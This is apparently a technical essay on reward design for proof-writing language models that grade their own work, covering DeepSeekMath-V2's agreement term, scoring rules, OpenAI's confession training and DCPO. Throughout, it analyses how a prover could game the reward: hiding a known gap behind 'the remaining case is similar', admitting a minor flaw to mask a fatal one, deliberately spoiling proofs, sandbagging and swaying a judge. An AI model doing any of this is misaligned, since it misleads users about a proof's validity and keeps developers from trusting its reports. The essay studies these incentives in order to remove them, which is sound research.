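All three contain $\tfrac{1}{2}p_{0.5}$, so only the remaining terms matter: $p_0$, $\tfrac{1}{2}$ and $p_1$. The model should report 1 if $p_1 > \tfrac{1}{2}$, 0 if $p_0 > \tfrac{1}{2}$, and 0.5 otherwise. (At exactly one half, reports tie.) The best report is the median of the model's belief about the verdict, as with any reward based on absolute error.

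Suppose the model assigns probabilities of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4 to verdicts of 0, 0.5 and 1. The expected agreement reward is then 0.45 for a self-score of 0, 0.65 for 0.5, and 0.55 for 1. The best self-score is 0.5, even though 1 is the most likely verdict, because 0.5 is never more than half a point from the verdict, while 1 has a 30 percent chance of being a full point off.

A user could easily take such a report to mean that the proof needs only small repairs, although the model assigns that verdict a probability of just 30 percent.

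### Why the weights drop out

The verifier's prompt contains the problem and the proof but not the self-analysis. Once the proof is written, the self-score therefore can't affect the verdict. The expected total reward for a self-score $x$ is

$$0.76\,\mathbb{E}[s] + 0.24\,(1 - \mathbb{E}|x - s|)$$

The first part is the same for every $x$, and multiplying the second part by a positive number doesn't change which $x$ is best, so any $\alpha$ and any positive $\beta$ would lead to the same self-score. In the example, the mean verdict is 0.55, and the total rewards for self-scores of 0, 0.5 and 1 are 0.526, 0.574 and 0.550.

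The weights do affect how much the model loses by choosing badly. Reporting 1 instead of 0.5 changes the expected reward by $0.24 \times (p_1 - 0.5)$, which is 0.12 when a verdict of 1 is certain but only 0.0024 when its probability is 51 percent. Training would probably teach the model to avoid obvious misreports well before it learned exactly where the threshold lies. (The weights also matter when the model chooses between proofs, which is where spoiling could occur.)

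If the verifier could read the self-analysis, the weights would also affect the choice of self-score. Suppose that in the example a confident self-analysis with a self-score of 1 moved probability $\delta$ from a verdict of 0 to a verdict of 1. Both terms would increase, and because the weights sum to 1, the expected reward for claiming a 1 would be $0.550 + \delta$. A shift of just 2.5 percentage points would make the expected reward for claiming a 1 higher than for reporting 0.5.

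Judges can be swayed in this way. *OPD Before RL* (2026) describes a model trained against a judge that graded its whole response using a rubric. The model increasingly claimed that its responses satisfied the rubric, even when they lacked a required derivation or explanation, and the judge could still give them high scores. To measure the effect, the researchers regraded responses with a judge that had to quote supporting text for each point. They removed credit if the quotation was missing or was just a heading. DeepSeek's verifier never receives the self-analysis, but it would still receive any such claims the prover wrote into the proof.

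### Doubt without a flaw to point to

The median result also assumes a meta-score of 1, which the meta-verifier's instructions make unrealistic in one common situation. Suppose the model has searched its proof and found nothing wrong, but still gives the verdicts probabilities of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4 because the proof is long and similar proofs often fail.

If the model reports 0.5 without naming a flaw, its grade doesn't follow from its analysis, and the meta-score should be 0.5. This halves the expected agreement reward, from 0.65 to 0.325. If the model reports 1 and names no flaw, its grade is consistent with its analysis, so the meta-score stays at 1 and the expected reward stays at 0.55. The model could make up a flaw to justify the 0.5, but a meta-verifier that detected this would give it 0.

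So the published rubric rewards reporting the median only if the model can support its doubts with a real flaw. If it can't find one, a self-score of 1 earns more than a self-score of 0.5 whenever $p_1$ is above $(1 - p_{0.5})/4$. In the example, that threshold is 0.175 instead of 0.5. A model trained to maximise this reward would tend not to mention a general suspicion that its proof is wrong, although a user would want to know. RLCR avoids this problem because it rewards accurate confidence whether or not the analysis explains it.

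### What three grades leave out

A model should report 1 whether it assigns a 51 percent or a 99 percent probability to a verdict of 1. It can't report this difference in confidence because the prompt allows only the three grades "and nothing else".

This matters for both of DeepSeek's uses of the self-score. When the model revises a proof until it gives itself a 1, it may stop with a 49 percent chance that the verifier would still find a flaw. When it chooses the best of 32 attempts, many may share the top self-score. Suppose the attempts' chances of getting a 1 from the verifier were spread evenly from 51 to 99 percent. All 32 would get a self-score of 1, so a random choice among them would have a 75 percent chance on average. If the model stated probabilities instead, it could choose the attempt with a 99 percent chance.

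*An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (Moshkov, Ge et al., 2026) explains why a stopping rule should be much stricter than one half. The paper's proof-search system, built on NVIDIA's Nemotron models, stops working on a problem once it accepts a proof. Wrongly accepting a proof therefore ends the search with an invalid result, while wrongly rejecting one only loses time, since the proof stays available for revision.

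Moshkov and colleagues tested several acceptance rules on 300 proofs, using a jury of three other companies' models to decide which were correct. Requiring all 16 verifier judgements to be 1 let through 1.1 percent of the incorrect proofs but rejected 81.3 percent of the correct ones. Requiring only 14 of 16 let through 17 percent of the incorrect proofs, and requiring 12 let through 25.4 percent. They chose the unanimous rule. A self-score that is 1 whenever success is more likely than failure can't support a rule this strict.

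### A ranked score in the same place

The ranked probability score can be added to DeepSeek's formula with little change. Let the model state two numbers in its self-analysis: the probability $u$ that the verdict will be at least 0.5, and the probability $v$ that it will be 1. Then replace $1 - |s' - s|$ with

$$1 - \tfrac{1}{2}\left[(u - a_u)^2 + (v - a_v)^2\right]$$

As before, $a_u$ and $a_v$ are 1 if these events happen and 0 if they don't. This reward also runs from 0 to 1, and it equals the original when a model puts all its probability on one grade. But a model can now get a higher reward by stating its uncertainty. The table compares the two rewards for a finished proof, again with a meta-score of 1.

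| Beliefs about verdicts 0, 0.5 and 1 | Best self-score | Expected agreement reward | Best $u$ and $v$ | Expected ranked reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.49, 0, 0.51 | 1 | 0.510 | 0.51, 0.51 | 0.750 |
| 0.01, 0, 0.99 | 1 | 0.990 | 0.99, 0.99 | 0.990 |
| 0.3, 0.3, 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.650 | 0.7, 0.4 | 0.775 |
| 0.4, 0.2, 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.600 | 0.6, 0.4 | 0.760 |
| 0, 1, 0 | 0.5 | 1.000 | 1, 0 | 1.000 |

With the ranked reward, if a model assigns a 51 percent chance to success but claims certainty, its expected reward falls from 0.75 to 0.51. A developer could then stop revising when $v$ passed a chosen threshold, such as 0.95. The ranked reward also distinguishes the last two rows, which both lead to a self-score of 0.5 in the original scheme. In one, the model is very uncertain about the verdict, and in the other it is certain of minor errors.

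A Brier score over the three grades would elicit the same probabilities. Rescaled to run from 0 to 1, it would give an honest report 0.67 on average with the beliefs in the third row. But it ignores the order of the grades, while the ranked score gives partial credit for a near miss, as DeepSeek's absolute error already does.

Either change would have drawbacks. The meta-verifier would need new instructions for checking whether a set of probabilities fits the flaws listed. Oesterheld and Conitzer's theorem also applies, so basing the reward on the full set of probabilities can favour a worse proof whose verdict is easier to predict.

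### What DeepSeek's results show

Shao and colleagues tested self-scores on 31 problems from the 2024 shortlist for the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). They ran 32 independent attempts at each problem. In each attempt, the model wrote a proof and a self-analysis, then revised the proof up to seven times, stopping early if it gave its own proof a score of 1. The final verifier graded each resulting proof by a majority vote over 32 analyses.

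The average grade rose substantially as the revision limit increased. The proof with the best self-score for each problem also received a significantly higher grade than the average of the 32, so the self-scores helped predict which proofs the verifier would grade higher.

This is evidence about ranking, which is weaker than evidence about calibration. Suppose the verifier gave a score of 1 to 60 percent of the proofs that the prover had scored 1, and to 10 percent of the others. Choosing proofs by self-score would then greatly improve the results, even though 40 percent of the prover's claims of a perfect proof would be false. DeepSeek's own verifier also graded the proofs, and the agreement term had trained the prover to predict verdicts from that line of verifiers. The test is therefore better evidence about whether the prover honestly reports the verdict it expects than about whether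 it honestly reports the proof's validity.

The contest results are more impressive, but they provide less evidence about the self-score. For the hardest problems, Shao and colleagues started with 64 proofs and analysed each 64 times. In each round, they took the 64 proofs with the highest average grades, paired each with eight analyses, and had the model write revised proofs. The search ended when a proof passed all 64 analyses or after 16 rounds.

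Human experts then graded the best proofs. The system solved five of the six problems from the 2025 IMO, and four of six from the 2024 China Mathematical Olympiad with partial credit on a fifth. Both scores were at gold-medal level. On the 2024 Putnam, a contest for North American undergraduates, it scored 118 out of 120, compared with a top human score of 90. The same final model wrote and checked the proofs, but the search ranked them by the grades from separate checks, not by the self-score attached to each proof.

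Shao and colleagues say that when the model hadn't fully solved a problem, it typically identified the real issues in its proof. The reward should encourage this kind of disclosure, but they don't count the cases.

DeepSeekMath-V2 also doesn't report how often each self-score matched the verdict, or how much the prover's false claims decreased after the reward changed. A three-by-three table of self-scores against verdicts would provide most of this information. The paper doesn't compare different weights or train a second prover without the agreement term. The prompt's instructions and warning alone might account for some of the improvement.

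The closest work to the missing comparison is on agents that act in an environment. *Utilizing and Calibrating Hindsight Process Rewards via Reinforcement with Mutual Information Self-Evaluation* (2026) rewards an agent for results, for evaluating its own actions favourably, and for keeping that evaluation in line with how often it succeeds. Agents trained without the last reward were overconfident, and including it improved both their evaluations and their choice of actions. This suggests that an agreement term can help, but those agents also had a direct incentive to rate themselves highly, whereas DeepSeek's prover gains nothing from a high self-score unless the verifier's score is also high.

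*Soft-SVeRL* (2026) explains why it matters that the verdict comes from outside the prover. If a single model both writes answers and supplies the grades used as its reward, training can raise the reward by making the grades more lenient. The result is "always-yes collapse", in which the model approves everything and the reward no longer favors better answers. DeepSeek's prover can't change the verifier's parameters by raising its self-score. However, it starts training as a copy of the verifier, so the two may well overlook the same kinds of error.

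### Later systems that use or change the reward

DeepSeek reused the method almost at once. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) reports that Speciale, an experimental version trained only on reasoning tasks, was trained with the DeepSeekMath-V2 data and reward method to improve its proofs. The report doesn't repeat the reward weights or give results for self-scores. Its formula for the training algorithm subtracts the group's average reward but doesn't divide by the standard deviation. That division had pushed forecasts to extremes in Bereket and Leskovec's experiments.

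Others kept parts of the system but left out the reward for self-assessment. *Achieving Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Reasoning via Simple and Unified Scaling* (2026) uses DeepSeekMath-V2 to grade whole solutions as 0 or 1. The model being trained also practises repairing its recent failed proofs, but its reward for a proof is only the grade.

*QED-Nano* (2026) presents a much smaller prover, with four billion parameters. According to *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (2026), the model first imitated proofs written by DeepSeekMath-V2 and then learned from rewards based on grading rubrics. When given more computing time, it writes a pool of proofs and repeatedly merges random selections of them into new ones. It then compares the remaining proofs in pairs, keeping the better of each pair until one is left. This raised its score on IMO-ProofBench, a set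 of olympiad-style problems, from 40.0 to 56.9 percent, using about 22 times as many tokens. Pairwise comparison can select a proof even when many would share the same top grade, but it gives no estimate of whether that proof is correct.

The Nemotron system is the clearest departure. For reinforcement learning, Moshkov and colleagues largely followed DeepSeek's reward but set $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0$, which removed the agreement term. In July 2026 their full system scored 30 out of 42 at the IMO, as marked by official graders, one point above the gold-medal threshold. That system combined the model trained by reinforcement learning with two other versions, one of which had learned by imitation from proofs that all included a self-evaluation and from 52,016 examples of meta-verification.

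This result shows that a system can reach that level without rewarding its prover for accurate self-scores. It doesn't show that the agreement term is useless, because Moshkov and colleagues didn't train a matching prover with $\beta = 0.24$. They give no reason for dropping the term, but it may be that their system has little need for the prover's self-assessment because it obtains 16 separate verdicts on each proof. A user who has only the prover lacks those verdicts and so has more need for its self-assessment.

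Their results also show a limit on what agreement with a verifier can achieve. At the end of the contest, both their own verifier and the jury of other companies' models estimated a score of about 32 points, two more than the official graders gave. The difference came entirely from problems 3 and 6, on which each submission received one point. In the test of 300 proofs, one proof received a 1 in all 24 judgements by the three Nemotron versions, although it relied on an invalid symmetry argument and its conclusion had an explicit counterexample. Given those verdicts, DeepSeek's agreement term would have awarded the full 0.24 for a self-score of 1.

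## December 2025: what happens when admitting a gap lowers the proof's score

DeepSeek's verifier grades a proof without seeing the prover's self-analysis, so the prover can name a flaw there without pointing the verifier to it. That would change if a developer used one judge for the entire response, which is not DeepSeek's published design. Something similar can happen even under the published design. The prompt from Shao and colleagues allows the prover to present unresolved issues in its final response but does not specify where, and if the prover writes an admission into the proof itself, the verifier sees it.

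### The price of admitting a fatal gap

Take the induction proof that fails when five neighbours have five different colours. Assume the verifier scores the proof 0 if it detects the failing case and 1 if it doesn't. The model has detected the gap but can't repair it.

If the model hides the gap, it writes "the remaining case is similar", names no flaw and gives itself a 1. Let $q$ be the miss probability, the model's probability that the verifier gives full marks anyway. The model receives $\alpha + \beta$ if the verifier misses the gap and nothing if the verifier catches it, because the self-score is then a full point off. The expected reward is therefore $(\alpha+\beta)q$. The meta-verifier doesn't reduce it, since it is instructed to accept an analysis that names no flaws even if the proof has obvious errors.

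If the model discloses the gap, it names the failing case and gives itself a 0. The verifier reads this and also gives a 0. The proof term pays nothing, and the agreement term pays $\beta m$, where $m$ is the expected meta-score for a true disclosure. Hiding therefore pays when

$$q > \frac{\beta m}{\alpha + \beta}$$

With DeepSeek's weights of 0.76 and 0.24 and $m = 1$, hiding a gap has the higher expected reward when the chance that it goes undetected is above 0.24. At a 30 percent chance, the expected reward is 0.30 for hiding the gap and 0.24 for admitting it. A lower $m$ lowers this threshold. The meta-verifier gives 0.5 to a disclosure with inaccurate wording, even if the flaw is real. If this happens to one true disclosure in five and the rest get 1, $m$ is 0.9 and the threshold falls to 0.216.

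A minor gap lowers the proof's score by half a point when the verifier detects it, and the threshold is the same if $m = 1$. Disclosing the gap earns 0.62, and hiding it earns $0.5 + 0.5q$ on average.

The model could also admit a small flaw and conceal the fatal one. Suppose the induction proof also skips an easy detail that the verifier would penalize only if the model mentioned it. The model discloses only that detail and gives itself a 0.5. It earns 0.62 if the verifier misses the failing case and 0.12 otherwise, or $0.12 + 0.5q$ on average. For any given $q$, this never beats both full disclosure and full concealment. But a verifier that has been told about one flaw may stop looking for others. If the small admission raised $q$ from 0.3 to 0.6, the model would earn 0.42, more than either alternative.

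DeepSeek's self-analysis format would make concealment even easier. The model has to go through the steps it doubted and explain why the correct ones are correct, so a verifier that read the self-analysis could find a defence of the step that fails.

### Why a larger agreement term isn't enough

When the weights sum to 1 and $m = 1$, the threshold equals $\beta$, so raising $\beta$ encourages disclosure. But if $\beta$ exceeds $\alpha$, a model with little chance of success gets a higher expected reward by submitting a worthless proof and predicting a score of 0. If $\beta$ is no larger than $\alpha$, the threshold is at most one half, so hiding a known gap gives a higher expected reward whenever the verifier is more likely to miss the gap than to catch it, whatever the exact weights.

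A developer might try adding a bonus for each disclosure that the meta-verifier confirms. Suppose a gap has a 0.7 chance of being missed. With DeepSeek's weights, the bonus must be at least 0.46 for admitting the gap to score as well as hiding it, which brings the total for an admitted failure to 0.70. But a sincere proof with a 0.7 chance of a perfect verdict also scores 0.70 on average if the model gives itself a 1. With a slightly larger bonus, the model would score higher by planting a gap in that proof and admitting it. This problem isn't specific to these numbers, because the formula gives a hidden gap the same average score as sincere work with the same chance of passing. Any bonus large enough to make admitting a gap score higher than hiding it therefore also makes it score higher than the sincere work.

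### A second output with its own reward

In December 2025, OpenAI described a way to reward a model's admissions separately from its answer. It trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking to write reports called confessions. After the model answers, a system message (an instruction that doesn't come from the user) prompts it to report on that answer. The report lists the explicit and implicit instructions the answer should have followed, analyses whether it followed each one, and lists any uncertainties and judgement calls. A separate reward model scores the report on whether the list of instructions is complete, the analysis is accurate and the uncertainties are covered.

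Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, compare the report to an "anonymous tip line" where a model that cheated on the task can collect a reward for reporting itself and still keep the reward for the task. The ML Safety Newsletter's *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions* instead says that confession training replaces training on the task 25 percent of the time and uses separate examples. In both accounts, an admission can't lower the reward for the answer.

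This changes the condition for hiding a gap. Let $r$ be the probability that the judge of the report accepts a false claim that nothing is wrong, and $m$ the probability that it confirms a true admission. If an accepted report scores 1 and a rejected one scores 0, hiding the gap gives the report a higher expected score only when $r > m$. This condition doesn't depend on the weights $\alpha$ and $\beta$. For the induction proof with $m = 0.9$, the value that $r$ must exceed rises from 0.216 to 0.9.

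Barak and colleagues make the same comparison for a programming task. If a model has a 10 percent chance of passing the tests honestly and a 50 percent chance of passing them by cheating, cheating has the higher expected reward. The judge of the confession may be just as easy to trick, but an honest confession still has the higher expected reward if the judge verifies true confessions more than half the time. They expect this to be common, because checking one flaw the model points out is easier than searching a whole answer for flaws.

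### The evidence from confession training

OpenAI tested the trained model on datasets that differed from its training data and were designed to provoke hallucinations, broken instructions, scheming and reward hacking (exploiting the grader instead of doing the task). Averaged over these tests, the probability that the model broke its instructions and then failed to confess was 4.4 percent. As worded, this is a share of all runs, including those without a violation. If the model had misbehaved in 20 percent of all runs, for example, it would have failed to confess in 22 percent of those cases.

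The experiment most relevant to a fallible verifier used the same weak judge for both the answers and the confessions. Users asked for texts whose sentences had exact lengths, such as a letter alternating between 12 and 18 words, and the judge was bad at counting. The model learned to write "(12)" or "(18)" after a sentence regardless of its real length. As training continued, the judge became less able to detect failures in the answers, but the confessions improved, and by the end the model admitted nearly all of its failures.

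The result supports the view that $r > m$ is the condition that matters, since the same judge produced opposite behaviour in the two outputs. But word counts are a favourable case, because even a poor counter can confirm that one particular sentence is too short. The gap in the five-colour proof is similar, because a verifier told about it has to check only one arrangement of colours. Other gaps take as much work to confirm as to find, for example a doubt about whether an estimate holds uniformly over infinitely many cases. OpenAI doesn't report tests on mathematical proofs, and it describes the study as a proof of concept with limited computation and data.

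Barak and colleagues later compared confessions before and after a newer, somewhat improved training run. When the model had misbehaved, training generally made it more likely to name the objective it had violated, instead of only saying it was unsure. The exception was a test of sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, in which the model is told that its developers won't deploy it if it scores above 50 percent. In most of the apparent failures on this test, the model admitted giving wrong answers but didn't say it had done so to stay below the limit. A prover that spoils its work might similarly report that its proof is invalid without mentioning that it chose the invalid proof on purpose. The user would still learn not to rely on the proof, but the developer wouldn't learn that the reward had encouraged the prover to spoil its work.

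### One reward for every word, or a reward for each part

OpenAI collects the report in a separate message. A developer can get a similar effect within a single response by changing which words each reward affects.

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Let $Y$ be the tokens of the proof, including the reasoning before it, and $Z$ the tokens of the self-analysis and self-score. Write $\nabla \log \pi(Y)$ for the change in parameters that makes this proof more probable, and $\nabla \log \pi(Z \mid Y)$ for the change that makes this report more probable once the proof is written. With one reward for the whole response, the average update follows

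$$(\alpha s + \beta A)\,\big[\nabla \log \pi(Y) + \nabla \log \pi(Z \mid Y)\big]$$

where $A$ is the agreement term, including any meta-score. Every token gets credit for everything that went well. With restricted credit, each part gets only its own:

$$\alpha s\,\nabla \log \pi(Y) + \beta A\,\nabla \log \pi(Z \mid Y)$$

This removes two terms. The first multiplies the proof's tokens by $\beta A$ and reinforces proofs whose verdicts are easy to predict, which causes spoiling. The second multiplies the report's tokens by $\alpha s$ and reinforces reports that happened to accompany a good verdict. This second effect is only noise that averages out if the verifier never sees the report, but if it does, training reinforces reports that lead the verifier to give a better verdict, including those that leave out a gap.

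Restricting the credit therefore helps a great deal in the variant where the verifier reads the whole response. Hiding a fatal gap now earns the report $\beta q$ and disclosing it earns $\beta m$, so hiding is better rewarded only when $q > m$, the same condition as for confessions.

Disclosing a gap still lowers the verdict, and training still rewards the reasoning according to the verdict. If the model reports every gap it notices, reasoning that uncovers an unrepairable gap always leads to a verdict of 0, while reasoning that overlooks it sometimes leads to a 1. Training would therefore favour checking less carefully. OpenAI's design avoids this because the confession never affects the reward for the main answer. A developer who trains on a single response would need to restrict the credit and also hide the report from the verifier.

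### Decoupled rewards for stated confidence

*Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* tests restricted credit on questions with checkable answers. The model writes its reasoning and answer, then a marker, then its confidence. The method, called DCPO, gives tokens before the marker only the usual correctness reward and tokens after it only a calibration reward. It compares each reward with its own group average. The same parameters still produce the reasoning, the answer and the confidence.

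The main reason given for the separation is that accuracy and calibration conflict. If an overconfident model is more confident in its right answers than its wrong ones, making right answers more probable raises its average confidence, while better calibration requires lower confidence. However, the proof leaves out that more right answers also mean higher accuracy. If one percentage point of probability moves from wrong answers to right ones, accuracy rises by one point, and average confidence rises by at most one point because every stated confidence lies between 0 and 1. The gap between confidence and accuracy therefore can't widen. RLCR's Brier penalty doesn't work against accuracy in such a model either, because it deducts far more for a confident wrong answer than for a confident right one.

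The measurements are more persuasive than the theorem. On five mathematics benchmarks, Qwen3-8B averaged 60.8 percent accuracy and a calibration error of 0.128 with DCPO, compared with 56.5 percent and 0.139 with RLCR. When the researchers removed the separation from DCPO, accuracy fell to 57.3 percent and the calibration error doubled to 0.258.

Part of RLCR's apparent loss of accuracy comes from the prompt. A model trained only for correctness scored 60.4 percent when it just answered, but 57.4 percent when it also had to state its confidence. RLCR scored less than a point below this 57.4 percent baseline. It beat the baseline on the three easier benchmarks but scored 7.2 and 4.2 points lower on the two hardest, both from the AIME contest. An AIME year has only 30 problems, so these differences are uncertain, but they are consistent with RLCR's formula, which gives only a weak incentive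 to improve on hard problems.

A second reason for DCPO's design is that whether a single answer is right is a noisy guide to confidence. DCPO therefore sets a target halfway between the response's own outcome and the average accuracy of the eight responses in its group. This target improves stability, but the reward is minus the absolute distance to it, so the model does best by reporting the target's median rather than its mean. Suppose the group's accuracy is 0.7 and the model thinks its own answer has a 0.7 chance of being right. The target is 0.85 if the answer is right and 0.35 if it is wrong, so the best report is 0.85. That report has an expected reward of −0.15, compared with −0.21 for the honest report of 0.7. With squared error, the best report would be the probability-weighted mean of the two targets, which is 0.7. DCPO's theorem about calibration assumes a strictly proper rule,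 which its reward isn't, and restricting credit to the right words doesn't change that.

### Does restricted credit remove the motive for spoiling?

In the earlier example, when the Brier score alone is the reward for the whole response, a worthless proof scores 0, while a sincere attempt with a success probability of 0.7 averages −0.21. With restricted credit, the proof's tokens receive an average reward of $0.7\alpha$ for the sincere attempt and nothing for the worthless one. The agreement term no longer affects the comparison, so the developer can make $\beta$ as large as they like. Even the log score, which led Damani and colleagues' model to give deliberately wrong answers, doesn't reward choosing a worse proof here.

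The limit that Oesterheld and Conitzer proved also no longer applies, because their theorem concerns one expert who maximises one total. Restricted credit in effect creates two experts, one who writes the proof and is rewarded by the verdict, and another who takes the proof as given and is rewarded by the forecast's score. The proof's tokens receive more reward on average for the bold draft, whose mean verdict is 0.6, than for the safe draft, whose verdict is certain to be 0.5. The report can then state a probability for each of the three grades under a strictly proper rule, and its score creates no incentive to write the safer draft.

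The incentive disappears in theory, but both experts share one set of parameters, so an update meant for the report can change how the model writes proofs. This may have happened in one DCPO experiment, where accuracy fell from 60.8 to 56.3 percent when the calibration training was off-policy, meaning that it used responses the current model hadn't just written. The researchers attribute the drop to interference with reasoning the model had already learned. DCPO's normal version was as accurate as training for correctness alone, which suggests that the model didn't spoil its answers, but it wasn't given an easy way to do so. A more direct test would be to repeat Damani and colleagues' guessing game, in which the prompt offers an answer that is never right.

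Restricted credit also has a drawback. Under a single reward, reasoning that uncovers a flaw gets some credit even if the model can't fix the flaw, because it makes the self-score more accurate. Restricted credit rewards that reasoning only if it improves the verdict. The report then depends on doubts the model had while trying to write a good proof, or on a fresh check after the proof is finished.

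### Omissions that the judge can't see

Rewarding the admission separately doesn't stop the model from submitting a bad proof. A prover that writes "the remaining case is similar" and passes the verifier keeps its full reward even if it reports the gap, so training reinforces both bluffing and admitting it. A developer will be tempted to use the admission to correct the verifier's verdict. That would penalize disclosure again or, with restricted credit, discourage the model from noticing gaps at all. The ML Safety Newsletter warns that confessions may lose effectiveness if developers use them to train away the behaviour they reveal.

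The judge must also detect what a report omits, using only the report and the answer, because OpenAI trains its confessions without reference labels showing whether the model complied. When a gap is subtle, the judge is more likely to accept a report that omits it, which raises $r$, and less likely to confirm a true disclosure, which lowers $m$. If the judge accepts omissions 95 percent of the time and confirms true disclosures 80 percent of the time, a report that hides the gap earns more reward on average, however carefully the developer has separated the rewards.

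DeepSeek's meta-verifier would be a poor choice for this job on its own. It never penalises failing to mention a gap, so $r$ would be 1 and admitting the gap could never score higher. It works in DeepSeek's formula only because the agreement term also compares the self-score with a verdict on the proof.

OpenAI found that almost all of its missed confessions came from real confusion, either because the instructions were ambiguous or because the model hadn't realised its mistake. In a proof, the second kind would be a gap the model never noticed, and rewarding honesty can't make the model report it. Barak and colleagues add that a model may answer the report's questions honestly but leave out problems that nobody thought to ask about. A developer could ask a prover to account for every case and every cited result separately, which would turn some omissions into false statements. The judge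 would still have to recognise that a statement such as "the remaining case is similar" is false.

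## 2026: how much weight the agreement term can bear

RLCR and DeepSeekMath-V2 give a single reward to the whole response. Under such a reward, a proof can earn more simply because its verdict is easy to predict, and this advantage grows with $\beta$. A developer who keeps a single reward therefore has to control spoiling through the weights. If the agreement term is a proper score, $\beta$ has an exact limit, and experiments published in 2026 trained models with $\beta$ above and below that limit.

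### One inequality, checked at zero confidence

Let the reward be $\alpha \cdot a + \beta \cdot S(c, a)$, where $a$ is 1 for a correct outcome and 0 otherwise, and $S$ is a smooth proper score. An attempt with success probability $p$ and an honest report earns on average

$$G(p) = \alpha p + \beta\,[\,p\,S(p,1) + (1-p)\,S(p,0)\,]$$

As in the earlier theory of forecasters who influence outcomes, spoiling never pays if this curve never falls. Its slope is

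$$\alpha + \beta\,[\,S(p,1) - S(p,0)\,]$$

The terms that come from changing the report cancel because $S$ is proper. Under a proper rule, $S(c,1)$ never falls and $S(c,0)$ never rises as $c$ increases, so the slope is smallest at zero. A better attempt therefore always pays at least as much as a worse one if

$$\alpha \ge \beta\,[\,S(0,0) - S(0,1)\,]$$

The bracket is the score for correctly predicting certain failure minus the score for incorrectly predicting it. Damani and colleagues proved a version of this condition that has to hold at every probability, but checking it at zero is enough.

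For the Brier score the bracket is $0 - (-1) = 1$, so the condition is $\alpha \ge \beta$. The spherical score gives the same condition. RLCR weights its two terms equally, so it meets the condition with equality.

Suppose a developer exceeds this limit, with $\alpha = 0.4$ and $\beta = 0.6$. A sincere attempt with $p = 0.2$ earns $0.08 - 0.096 = -0.016$ on average, while a page of nonsense with a stated confidence of 0 earns 0. Giving up earns more than a sincere attempt whenever $p$ is below $1 - \alpha/\beta$, which is one third here. The slope of $G$ turns positive at half that value, one sixth, so between one sixth and one third a slightly better attempt earns slightly more, but still less than giving up. Training that moves in small steps might therefore keep improving the proofs in this range, as long as the model never happens to try giving up.

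### Log scores need a floor

For the log score, $S(0,1)$ is minus infinity, so no positive $\beta$ is safe. The developer can fix this by not letting the stated confidence go below some floor $\varepsilon$. The condition at the floor is

$$\alpha \ge \beta \ln\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}, \qquad \text{or} \qquad \varepsilon \ge \frac{1}{1 + e^{\alpha/\beta}}$$

With equal weights, the floor is 0.27, the same probability at which the expected reward for RLCR's log version was lowest. With DeepSeek's weights of 0.76 and 0.24, the floor is 0.04. Without a floor, DeepSeek's weights would make giving up better than an honest attempt whenever $p$ is below about 0.11.

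A floor of 0.27 hides a lot of information, because a model with a 5 percent chance of success and one with a 25 percent chance must both state 27 percent. A floor of 0.04 hides much less. With either floor, attempts below it all earn the same expected reward if the floor is exactly at the limit, so a developer who wants the model to keep improving its weakest proofs should use a slightly smaller $\beta$. The floor of 0.001 in *Rewarding Doubt* would require $\alpha$ to be at least 6.9 times $\beta$. Bani-Harouni and colleagues didn't need that ratio because they rewarded only the stated confidence.

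### The same limit for DeepSeek's three grades

DeepSeek's agreement term isn't a proper score for probabilities, so the derivation above doesn't cover it. The condition $\alpha \ge \beta$ still follows from its published formula when the meta-score is 1.

Call a revision an improvement if it lowers neither the chance of a verdict of at least 0.5 nor the chance of a 1. We can then match each possible verdict $s$ on the old proof with a verdict $s + d$ on the new one, where $d$ is never negative. Let $x$ be the best self-score for the old proof. The distance between two numbers grows by at most $d$ when one of them moves by $d$, so

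$$|x - (s + d)| \le |x - s| + d$$

If the model keeps the self-score $x$, the improvement raises the expected verdict by the average of $d$ and the expected absolute error by at most that much. The total reward therefore changes by at least $(\alpha - \beta)$ times the average of $d$, and choosing a new self-score can only help. The argument doesn't depend on the number of grades.

The limit is also tight. If a worthless proof goes from a certain verdict of 0 to a 30 percent chance of a 1 and a 70 percent chance of a 0, the best expected reward rises from 0.24 to 0.396 with DeepSeek's weights, but falls from 0.60 to 0.54 with weights of 0.4 on the verdict and 0.6 on agreement.

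DeepSeek's proof term has more than three times the weight of its agreement term, so a worthless proof should never beat a sincere one under these assumptions. The reward can still favour a worse proof when neither draft improves on the other in the sense defined above. In the earlier example, the bold draft has a higher mean verdict than the safe one but earns 0.60, compared with 0.62 for the safe draft. The bold draft earns more only if its chance of a 1 is above 0.62.

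The assumption about the meta-score matters more. Suppose a model gives its proof a 10 percent chance of a 1 and a 90 percent chance of a 0 only because the problem is hard, without having found a flaw. If it reports 0 and names no flaw, the meta-score should be 0.5 because the grade doesn't follow from the analysis. The expected total is then $0.076 + 0.24 \times 0.9 \times 0.5 = 0.184$. Reporting 1 gives an expected total of 0.10. A deliberately broken proof whose flaw the model names correctly earns 0.24. Under the published rubric, the model therefore gains by breaking its proof whenever its chance of a 1 is below about 0.19. Raising $\alpha$ narrows this range but can't close it, because an honest attempt with almost no chance of a 1 earns only about half the agreement term.

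### When a serious attempt costs something

Writing a serious proof takes more tokens than writing nonsense. If the developer penalises long outputs, the attempt must earn back that penalty. Let $e$ be the extra cost of a sincere attempt. With the Brier score, the attempt pays if

$$(\alpha - \beta)\,p + \beta p^2 > e$$

If an attempt carries a penalty of 0.02, then with weights of 0.76 and 0.24 it is better than giving up when $p$ is above about 0.04. With equal weights of 0.5, the first term disappears and $p$ must be above 0.2. When $\alpha = \beta$, the curve has zero slope at $p = 0$, so even a tiny penalty makes giving up the better choice on the hardest problems. DeepSeek's agreement term leaves the same margin at low $p$, since an extra percentage point of success there is worth $\alpha - \beta$, or 0.52 points.

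### Non-hackable reward schemes

In July 2026, Tan and colleagues extended the condition to schemes in which the reward for a correct answer can be any smooth function of the stated confidence $c$. They write the reward as $f(c)$ for a right answer and $g(c)$ for a wrong one, and call the pair a non-hackable confidence reward scheme if it has three properties. Higher confidence must raise the reward for right answers and lower it for wrong ones. Reporting confidence honestly must maximize the expected reward. The expected reward for an honest report must also rise with the chance of being right, a property they call "best effort".

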